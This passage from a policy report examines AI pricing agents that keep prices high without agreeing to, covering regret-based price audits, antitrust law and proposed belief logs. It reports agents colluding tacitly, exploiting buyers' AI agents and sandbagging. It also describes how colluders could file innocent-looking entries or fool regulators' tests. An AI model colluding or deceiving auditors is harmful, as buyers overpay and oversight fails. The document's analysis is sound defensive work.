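To find out whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers rewound the runs to an early period and replaced an agent's plan with advice to avoid a price war. Its next price was 0.039 higher on average. When they inserted advice to undercut the competitor instead, the price was 0.038 lower. They also erased the agent's insights, which may have affected prices too, but that can't explain why the two kinds of advice moved prices in opposite directions. This test is much like changing North's entry on bidder 17 and rerunning the auction, and it showed that the written text affected the agent's prices.

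An auditor shouldn't rely on finding sentences about price wars. Fewer than 0.3% of the agents' sentences mentioned them, so agents usually kept prices high without stating this worry. Advice to avoid price wars also affected agents less when their instructions stressed profitability, which suggests that these agents were already inclined to avoid price wars without writing it down.

The evidence that these agents punish price cuts is weaker than the evidence for the Q-learning programs. When a competitor's last price was a dollar lower, agents with the profitability instruction charged about 10 cents less in the next period, and those with the undercutting instruction charged about 2 cents less. This is a correlation in ordinary play, and forcing a price cut would be a better test of punishment.

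Fish and colleagues found similar effects among bidders, a finding that matters more to the hospital chain's suppliers than to the chain. Two agents repeatedly bid for an item worth the same to both. When told that lower bids mean higher profits, each earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value per auction, compared with 0.6% when told that higher bids win more often.

Other recent experiments suggest a need to watch more than prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes firms run by language models that divided up markets for several goods without communicating. It also cites a 2026 paper by Affonso in which shopping platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of buyers' AI agents. A wholesaler and a marketplace could therefore cause the hospital chain to overpay without ever making a deal with each other.

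### What happened at the petrol pump

Evidence from real markets is harder to get because firms rarely disclose their software. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations had bought it, so they looked for sudden changes in pricing patterns that are typical of software. A simple comparison would be distorted if stations adopted software because their local markets were changing, so the researchers used adoption by the station's headquarters, which is less likely to depend on conditions in one town.

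A 2020 working paper by Assad and colleagues found that margins rose at fuel stations that adopted pricing software, but only if they had local competitors. This counts against the innocent explanation that the software got better at judging what drivers would pay, since stations without competitors should then have gained too. In markets with exactly two stations, margins did not change when one station adopted the software, but rose 28% when both did.

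We would expect this pattern if the programs had learned not to undercut each other. But the study uses prices to infer which stations used software, so it can't show what the programs had learned or whether competing stations' software shared information through its supplier. An auditor would need the programs or their logs to find out.

### Collusion without an agreement

Even if the petrol stations' programs learned to keep prices high, their owners may not have broken the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against price-fixing, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits anticompetitive agreements and "concerted practices". Courts describe an agreement as a "meeting of minds" in the United States and a "concurrence of wills" in the EU. They can't observe either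 directly, so successful cases nearly always include evidence that the firms communicated.

*Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2019) describes two managers who each buy a pricing program without understanding how it works or knowing that the other has done the same. The programs learn to reward high prices and punish low ones. Harrington counts this as collusion in the economic sense, but argues that it is legal in the United States because the managers never agreed to anything. *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion* (Brambilla, 2025) finds a similar gap in EU law.

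In *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, Sethi (2026) disagrees and argues that existing American law can cover these programs. Courts tolerate tacit collusion among people because they see no way to ban it without punishing innocent firms, but Sethi argues that the assumptions behind this tolerance don't hold for algorithms.

A record of what each program expects from its rival would not settle whether the firms had agreed on prices. Suppose Mill's entry reads "Harbour will match any price cut, so stay at 60." This would show why Mill kept its price up, but not that it had agreed to do so. Any sensible manager considers how competitors will react, and one American judge asked how a court could possibly order a firm not to. A court can infer a conspiracy from parallel prices together with other evidence that the firms did not act independently. An entry such as "Harbour accepted our offer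 to stay at 60" could provide that evidence, because it refers to a communication that investigators can look for.

### Looking inside the program

Harrington proposes prohibiting certain properties of pricing programs, so that a regulator would no longer need to prove an agreement. The obvious candidate is a rule that rewards a rival for high prices and punishes it for low ones. A regulator could look for such a rule in the program's code or test for it by running the program on invented market data.

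For example, the regulator could give Mill a long history in which both wholesalers charged 60 dollars, then show it a week in which Harbour charged 59. If Mill responds with 58, that may be ordinary competition, since Mill would otherwise lose its customers. If Mill drops to 52, well below what it needs to win the customers back, and later returns to 60, that looks much more like punishment. The regulator would also have to vary costs and demand, because some competitive programs might change their prices sharply too.

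Hartline and colleagues argue that inspecting code would take experts a lot of time and might cost firms their trade secrets, and that experts can learn little from a neural network's code about how it will behave. Tests can cover only a tiny share of the situations a program might face, and a firm could hide its program's behaviour from them, as Volkswagen did with its cars' emissions.

A language-model seller adds another problem because the property being tested may depend on a sentence in its instructions or on plans it wrote earlier. The regulator would have to test the whole agent, with its actual prompt and memory. Asking the model is no substitute for this test. ChatGPT answered no when Fish and colleagues asked whether it would lead a seller into collusion, although the GPT-4 agents in their experiments had kept prices high.

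### Auditing the prices instead

Hartline and colleagues propose an audit that needs neither the code nor the seller's intentions. It asks whether the seller could have earned more by consistently replacing one of its prices with another, given what its rivals actually charged. This is called calibrated regret:

$$R = \max_{\sigma} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[(\sigma(p_t)-c)\,x_t(\sigma(p_t)) - (p_t-c)\,x_t(p_t)\Big]$$

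Here p_t is the price in round t, c is the seller's cost, and x_t(p) is how much the seller would have sold in that round at price p. The function σ replaces each price with another, for example changing every 60 to 58. A competitive seller's regret should approach zero as it learns.

Suppose again that Mill and Harbour can charge only 60 or 58 dollars. When both charge 60, Mill sells 500 boxes a week and earns 5,000 dollars, but it could have sold 1,000 boxes at 58 and earned 8,000. Its regret is 3,000 dollars a week, so it fails. If both charged 58, Mill's regret would be zero, because raising its price to 60 would lose it all its customers. Like Colosseum's regret for individual agents, this calculation holds everyone else's choices fixed. It therefore ignores Harbour's likely retaliation, which is the reason Mill's high price is profitable in the long run.

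The audit considers each of the seller's prices separately because a simpler version would miss some collusion. Hartline and colleagues give an example in which one seller can recognise buyers who are unwilling to pay much. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same price as its rival. No single price for all buyers would earn it more, so it would pass an audit that checked only for that. But it would earn more by lowering the 0.66 price to 0.60, and calibrated regret detects this.

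The auditor also has to estimate what Mill would have sold at prices it didn't charge. The original proposal requires Mill to charge every possible price occasionally and log the probability of each one. If Mill charges 58 with a probability of 5%, the auditor counts each week at 58 twenty times to estimate what would have happened if Mill had always charged 58. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops the requirement to try every price. For prices Mill never tries, the auditor assumes the sales figures, among those consistent with the data, that would make its regret highest. Mill passes if its regret is still low.

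The weak point is that the regulator may not know the seller's cost. The table shows Mill's weekly regret at 60 dollars under different assumptions.

| Assumed cost of a box | Profit at 60 | Profit at 58 | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 3,000 |
| 54 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 56 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |

The audit uses whichever plausible cost gives the seller the lowest regret. If the regulator knows only that a box costs Mill between 50 and 57 dollars, Mill passes. Hartline and colleagues found the same problem with simulated Q-learning sellers, which had high regret when the regulator knew their costs fairly precisely but low regret when it allowed for much higher costs. They conclude that the regulator may need to investigate what costs are reasonable in the market.

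An incompetent seller can also fail the audit. Hartline and colleagues accept this, because good learning algorithms that can pass already exist. But if penalties for collusion are severe, a regulator should want to know why a seller failed. A record of the seller's expectations could help. An entry such as "Harbour will start a price war if we cut" would suggest that Mill kept its price up for fear of retaliation, whereas "customers won't notice a lower price" would suggest that it misjudged demand. A colluder could easily write the second entry, so the auditor should use the regret to decide whom to investigate and treat the entry only as a lead.

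### Rules about rivals' data

Lawmakers have so far concentrated on software that pools competitors' information. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In 2024, the US Justice Department sued the company, alleging that landlords used the software to share confidential data and align their rents. In a settlement announced in November 2025, RealPage agreed not to use competing landlords' current confidential data when recommending rents. It may train its models on their confidential data only if the data are at least 12 months old.

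A federal court has approved a settlement of nearly $360 million for renters in the RealPage case (Strupp 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). A group of states maintains that the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage doesn't end their claims (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). A judge has also cancelled the March 2027 trial date in the District of Columbia.

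Two states passed broader rules in 2025. California's Assembly Bill 325 covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning one that two or more parties use and that relies on competitors' data to influence prices. The law prohibits using such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or coercing others to adopt the algorithm's recommended prices. It also makes cases easier to bring, because plaintiffs no longer have to begin by alleging facts that tend to rule out independent action. New York's law applies only to housing. It prohibits landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents with software that collects data from several landlords and uses the data to recommend rents. San Francisco had already banned rent-setting algorithms in 2024.

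These rules would probably not apply to Mill and Harbour if each wholesaler ran its own program and the programs tracked only public prices. Calvano and colleagues simulated this case, and a regret audit would cover it.

A duty to model rivals' goals could conflict with the rules on data. An operator that has to describe what Harbour wants will be tempted to find out more about Harbour, and the most useful information is often confidential. If both wholesalers rent their agents from one supplier that stores both sets of entries together, the supplier will hold the kind of pooled information that led to lawsuits against RealPage. Publishing the entries would also be risky. Fish and colleagues quote a law firm's warning that regulators could treat public statements about a pricing algorithm as communication with competitors.

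Most of this conflict disappears if the rule requires agents to record only the information about rivals that they use. Mill could then leave the entry on Harbour's goals blank, and its operator would have no reason to collect more data. The supplier should keep each client's entries separate and show them only to that client's auditor. The "Evidence" field could help enforce the rules on data, because an entry that cites Harbour's unpublished price list would reveal a breach.

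The form itself could raise prices. Mill would have to consider how Harbour might respond before each price change, and Fish and colleagues found that a single sentence about avoiding price wars made agents charge more. A regulator should run the same simulated market with and without the form before making it compulsory. If prices are higher with the form, the agent could fill it in after setting its price, but the auditor would then have a record that could not have influenced the price.

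## Proposed and existing rules for recording what agents believe

A seller can comply with pricing law without writing down what it expects its rivals to do, so a duty to keep such a record would have to come from outside pricing law. In the closest published design, by Li and colleagues, agents store beliefs as separate entries, and a program checks every change to them. Governments have also begun to say what agents should log, but they mostly ask for records of events, not beliefs.

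### A program that checks each change of belief

In this design, a belief is any claim that an agent stores and may act on, whether it concerns another agent or the weather. Each entry has five parts:

- Strength is how firmly the agent holds the claim.
- Uncertainty is how unsure the agent is about it. An agent might put the chance of a glove shortage at 50% after careful study, or because it has no idea.
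- The evidence trace links the claim to the messages, documents or tool results that support it.
- Source reliability is how far the agent trusts where the evidence came from.
- Vulnerability is how easily pressure or clever framing could shift the belief.

A new message cannot change an entry directly. A language model first turns the message into a proposed change, with its evidence attached. The program then traces the evidence to its origin and checks whether it supports the change. It can accept the change, shrink it, reject it, or hold it for verification. While a change is on hold, the agent may not act on it or pass it on.

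The program looks for changes that combine strong pressure with weak evidence, and scores the mismatch as

$$m = (1-q)\,\max(r,k)$$

Here q is the quality of the evidence, r is the pressure in the message, such as urgency or appeals to authority, and k is the risk that several sources are acting together. Suppose the selling agent's message about a winning bid near 80 has q = 0.3, r = 0.6 and k = 0.1. The mismatch is then 0.42. If a carrier's verified delivery notice raised q to 0.9, the mismatch would fall to 0.06.

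There is also a limit on how far an accepted change can move a belief:

$$B = \eta\,Q\,(1-u)(1-r)$$

Q is a broader measure of evidence quality, u is the agent's uncertainty, and η is a scaling factor. With η = 1, Q = 0.3, u = 0.5 and r = 0.6, the limit is 0.06. If North had given "the winning bid will be above 75" a strength of 0.2, the message could raise that strength to at most 0.26.

Under the formula, a very unsure agent can change its mind only slightly, however good the evidence, even though it usually has the most to learn. A designer who adopts the limit should probably reconsider the term that causes this.

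The program checks agreement among agents separately. It reduces a group's influence if the members' sources are not independent, their evidence is weak, they seem to be coordinating, or they all belong to one cluster. Claims that come from the same origin count as one piece of evidence. If South and Clinic both told North to expect bids near 80 because both had read the selling agent's message, North would still have only one source. The same rule might have helped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they treated one another's belief in an AI scorer as confirmation.

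Li and colleagues would rather limit changes in belief than rely on guesses about intent. North's program would only have to decide that one interested party's message was weak support for such a high price, not whether the selling agent had lied.

This approach offers little protection against willing colluders. If Clinic promises to stay out of next week's auction, North has good evidence that it will, so the program could approve the entry. An auditor could still find the entry afterwards if North wrote it honestly.

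The design also lets an agent simulate how its actions would change another agent's beliefs, and then choose the action that brings those beliefs closest to the ones it wants the other agent to hold. An auditor would learn a great deal from a log of these simulations, but an agent could also use the simulations to deceive others.

### What the prototype tests covered

Li and colleagues first tested a prototype on 1,013 requests that included images and invited a model to deceive. An AI judge decided which responses were unsafe. The researchers also measured how often each defence blocked harmless cases.

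| Defence | Requests for which an unsafe response got through | Harmless cases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.92% | 0% |
| Keyword filter | 38.01% | 11% |
| Language model's judgement alone | 3.65% | 25% |
| Belief-checking program | 8.19% | 1% |

The program offered a much better compromise than the other defences. The last column is based on only 100 harmless cases, and on a larger set the program blocked 2.47%. A second AI judge agreed with the first in about 82% of cases overall, but in only 55% of cases on sandbagging, where a model hides what it can do.

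How well the program works also depends heavily on its threshold, so a regulator that insisted on almost no false alarms could end up with no protection. When the researchers tuned the program to block at most 1% of harmless cases, it blocked none of them, but it let through as many unsafe responses as with no defence. With a limit of 5%, it let an unsafe response through for 6.71% of the 1,013 requests and blocked 2.96% of new harmless cases.

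In 400 attacks on an agent's tools and memory, the program cut the share in which the agent used the attacker's tool from 6.5% to zero. A plain list of approved tools also cut it to zero, so this test gives no reason to prefer the more complicated program.

A later experiment gave stronger evidence for it. Attackers had four rounds to shift an agent's beliefs, for example by repeating a claim from one source through several channels or by making many small changes. Without a defence, 74 of 240 unsafe changes went through. A list of verified sources let through 24. The full program let through none, and it allowed all 219 legitimate changes that the agent had approved. When the researchers removed the checks for shared sources and accumulated changes, 74 unsafe changes went through again. The program's protection therefore depended on those two checks, but the attacks targeted exactly the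 weaknesses they address. The researchers have not yet tested forged sources or a corrupted registry of trusted ones.

None of these experiments tested whether an auditor could detect real collusion. The first examined one model's answers, and the others examined attacks on a single agent. The results for Werewolf, the hidden-role game, come from simulating a trick in which one werewolf accuses another to earn the villagers' trust. The researchers assumed how trust would change with and without the program, then ran the simulation many times. The trick succeeded less often with the program, but that result depends on the researchers' assumptions, not on how actual players behave.

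### What existing rules ask for

The EU AI Act has the most developed legal duty to keep logs. Article 12 (reproduced in full at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum log contents, such as the times of each use and the people who verified a match, only for remote biometric identification systems. It does not mention beliefs or goals.

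These duties have not begun. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amendment moved the start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's high-risk list. AI in products that other EU safety laws cover has until 2 August 2028. Listed systems already on the market will be exempt unless somebody substantially modifies them, but those for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Firms will have to keep logs for at least six months, according to the technology vendor Flux Point Studios. Six months of logs could be too little to reveal two bidders taking turns over a year. North would probably fall outside the duty anyway, because the high-risk list covers uses such as hiring and law enforcement, not ordinary purchasing.

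*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI do together, because many serious failures come from confusion about roles, delegation and oversight, which such logs may not show. This reading would extend the logging duty to how people and systems share work, which is still different from one agent's view of another.

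Security agencies from Australia, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand come closer to asking for goals. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), they recommend keeping a unified log of all interactions between agents and monitoring agents' internal reasoning. They also advise operators to compare an agent's current objectives with an approved list before it acts, and to flag differences between its stated intentions and its behaviour. Checking objectives against the list could reveal a change in North's objective from "buy gloves cheaply" to "stay below 50 as agreed". But the advice is not binding, and it covers an agent's own goals, not what it thinks other agents want.

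In October 2026, the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published further voluntary advice for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) advises them to restrict agents to intended channels "to prevent unauthorized coordination", and to find and close other routes. This advice would have been useful before the ExploitGym tests. An operator can remove the opportunity to coordinate in a test, but not in a market where agents have to talk to one another.

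NIST, the American standards agency, is also working on how agents prove who they are and what they may do. A series that includes *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) covers this subject. Better identification could have prevented the coordination failure in the glove auction. If the chain's harness could have looked up bidder 17 in a registry, it would have found that the bidder was South, and nobody would have needed North's opinion about competing hospitals. But a registry would not have revealed a secret deal with Clinic.

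IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, names the problems most directly, listing miscoordination, conflict and collusion among the risks of using several agents. It warns that pricing agents could converge on high prices without any instruction to collude. It treats logging of an agent's actions, decisions and interactions as a core part of the agent. In October, CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reported that the government was considering tighter measures, and in November, AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) described standards still in development.

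IMDA also describes two communication standards. The Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools, and the Agent2Agent Protocol connects agents to one another. Standardized messages are easier for an auditor to collect and search. But an agent does not normally send a rival its private estimate of what the rival wants, so message logs would not contain it. A duty to record that estimate would therefore go beyond all of these rules.

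### Four possible duties

A legislator could ask for much less than a record of beliefs, or for considerably more.

| Duty | What an inspector could verify | Cost | Empty compliance | Systems it would exclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log events and messages | Whether the log is complete and matches other parties' logs | Much storage, little effect on performance | Bury the auditor in data, or leave a channel unlogged | Almost none |
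| Log stated other-agent models | Whether entries exist, predate the action and cite real evidence | A little text per decision; possible changes in behaviour | Write "wants the best price" every time | Programs that keep no such model, unless they may declare this |
| Make decisions pass through those models | Whether the deciding step receives other information, and whether edits change actions | An extra step, and worse decisions if the form omits something | Write vague entries or hide signals in them | Most systems that go straight from data to action |
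| Show by any method that collusion can be detected | How many planted colluders a method catches, and how many honest groups it flags | Hundreds of test runs, repeated after major changes | Test only on clumsy colluders | No particular design, but perhaps small operators |

The other duties depend on a log of events and messages. Without it, an auditor could not check whether North's entry cited a real message, or whether the selling agent had sent the same forecast to everyone. Agents should not be able to write to the log, and Australian Signals Directorate guidance recommends isolating them to prevent this. The guidance also warns that long chains of reasoning can make logs huge and repetitive, so operators will be tempted to leave the reasoning out.

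Short entries on other agents need much less space. Suppose a large buyer's agents enter 10,000 auctions a day, each against ten other bidders, and write one entry on each bidder. At about a kilobyte each, the 100,000 entries would take up 100 megabytes a day, or roughly 18 gigabytes over six months, which fits on an ordinary phone. If each entry took 200 tokens and a million tokens cost 10 dollars, writing them would cost 200 dollars a day, or two cents per auction.

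Human auditors would cost far more. At one minute per entry, an auditor could read 480 entries in an eight-hour day, so the buyer would need more than 200 auditors to read everything. Software would have to select which entries people read. Even if it wrongly flagged only one honest entry in a thousand, it would produce about 100 false flags a day.

A rule that an agent's decisions must pass through the entries gives the inspector firmer evidence to check. The inspector can examine the harness to see what information reaches the deciding step, and edit some entries to see whether the actions change. Li and colleagues' design partly follows this rule, because an agent cannot act on a change of belief while that change is on hold. The rule would suit a language-model agent that makes a few large purchases a day, but it would rule out a Q-learning program that sets prices from a table of expected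 profits, even if that program priced competitively.

Under the duty to show that collusion can be detected, the operator chooses the method, which might be records, probes, price audits or a combination. To show convincingly that a method flags fewer than 1% of honest groups, the operator would need about 300 test runs on honest groups with no false alarms. Even Li and colleagues' result of 0 unsafe changes in 240 is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 1.58%.

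The inspector should supply the test cases, including some where the agent refused to collude, and keep some of them secret. Otherwise an operator could pass with a detector that only recognises instructions to collude. This duty works poorly when the other agent belongs to a rival, because the operator cannot easily test its detector on that agent.

AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) reports that Singapore's IMDA has introduced a testing guide for agents and an accreditation scheme for testing firms. Accredited testers could help small operators that lack their own experts, but someone would still have to develop good tests for collusion.

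### The case for a duty and the case against

Li and colleagues argue that people cannot use current systems to answer basic questions about an agent's conduct, such as what changed its belief and which source was responsible. Checking the agent's outputs does not solve this, because a true statement can be part of a deception, as when one werewolf accuses another in the game Werewolf.

ASIS's *How to Set Up Your Reasoning Forensics Black Box* proposes a compulsory record of agents' intent for high-impact transactions. ASIS, an association of security professionals, says this record would give firms a legal safe harbour from liability. A trade association cannot grant that protection, and legislators should be reluctant to, because a firm could earn it with entries that only look convincing. The record would also name the policy or "training cluster" that an agent cites as the main reason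 for its decision. An agent can quote a policy from its prompt, but it cannot reliably know which training data influenced it.

The argument for requiring records is most persuasive when the agent writing the entry has no reason to lie, as with North's mistake about bidder 17 or an agent that has refused a secret deal. Such entries cost a few cents, and voluntary records would leave gaps wherever an operator chose not to keep them.

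Several researchers have provided arguments against requiring such records, though they were not discussing this requirement. Riemer and colleagues showed that an agent can deal well with others without describing their minds, so a required record may describe something that had no role in the agent's decision. Hartline and colleagues designed a price audit that needs neither the seller's code nor its intentions. Li and colleagues acknowledge the objection that a separate layer of beliefs adds complexity without clear gains and may accumulate errors as it puts each situation into words.

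A more serious worry is that regulators would get their best information from the agents that need the least watching. Colluding agents could file innocent-looking entries, and a busy regulator might take a complete set of forms as a sign that all was well. The duty could also encourage developers to build agents that are better at deceiving others.

This worry would be decisive if a clean record counted as proof of innocence. It matters less if auditors treat entries as leads and still examine prices, messages and conduct as before. Even then, checking entries leaves auditors less time for the other evidence, and nobody has yet measured which work uncovers more collusion per hour.

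### Accusations based on a guess

An agent's entry can also harm somebody who did nothing wrong. Suppose Clinic bids low for two weeks because its storeroom is full, and North writes, "Clinic wants to take turns winning." The entry is only a guess, and Clinic's bids fit many other goals. If a regulator treats it as testimony, Clinic may face an expensive investigation because a competitor's software misinterpreted its bids. A dishonest operator could also instruct its agent to write such entries about a rival.

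The form should therefore make the agent state whether it took another agent's goal from that agent's own words or inferred it. A quoted proposal, which the auditor can find in the message log, would justify questions to Clinic. An inference should justify only a closer look at evidence the auditor already has. Before a regulator acts on an entry, Clinic's operator should be able to see it, with North's confidential information removed, and respond.

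Errors may also affect some groups more than others. Li and colleagues point out that systems for detecting harmful speech can misclassify dialects. An agent that infers intentions from how people write could be more suspicious of a supplier whose staff write in a second language. Auditors should compare the rate of false suspicion across groups, which requires following up some cases that turn out to be innocent.

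### When the other agent is a person

North might also bargain with a human sales representative. A full entry could then include the statements that she "will accept 52", "is worried about missing her monthly target" and "believes that we have no other supplier". The first is an ordinary commercial judgement, but the second is a guess about her state of mind that a later agent could use to put pressure on her.

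Li's vulnerability score measures how easily pressure can change a belief. It helps protect the agent that holds the belief, but a stored score for a customer or supplier would help someone manipulate that person. Li and colleagues recognise this threat to what they call mental privacy. In their later experiments, they attach the score for pressure to a particular message, which makes the score easier to delete afterwards. They also recommend limiting access to specific purposes, keeping records only briefly, and letting people contest what the system has recorded.

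Short retention periods would hinder investigations into collusion, which may have to cover a year or more. EU law already addresses a similar conflict by requiring logs to be kept for at least six months unless data protection law requires otherwise. A sensible compromise would be to keep entries on software agents longer than entries on people. An entry on a person could record what she offered, what she said and what the agent expected her to do next, without speculating about her feelings, health or weaknesses. The auditor would lose some detail, but could still find out why North made its offer.

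This separation will not always be easy. A person may be writing the messages from an account that looks automated, or an agent may be passing on its owner's private circumstances. If the operator does not know whether it is dealing with a person or an agent, it should apply the rules for people.

### Limiting the duty to high stakes

Limiting the duty to fewer uses would weaken most objections about cost and privacy. ASIS limits its black box to high-impact transactions. A case study in IMDA's framework suggests how an operator might decide which uses to cover. Dayos, a company that automates office work, scores each kind of IT request by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. An agent handles the simplest 60% of requests by itself, and a reviewer checks a sample of its reasoning and confidence scores every two weeks.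 An engineer has to approve the agent's proposals for the next 30%, and the agent does not handle the riskiest 10%.

Sampling would work well for records of other agents too. An operator could collect entries on every large purchase but have people read only a random selection and any that a program flagged. Agents should not be able to predict which entries people will read.

The damage from collusion is easy to underestimate because it may be spread over many small transactions. A loss of 5,400 dollars on one glove auction might fall below any sensible threshold for a single transaction, but the same loss every week would come to about 280,000 dollars a year. Colluders could also split their purchases to stay under such a threshold. Legislators should instead set the threshold by an agent's total spending or sales over a year, and let regulators include smaller agents in markets where a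 few sellers or buyers dominate.
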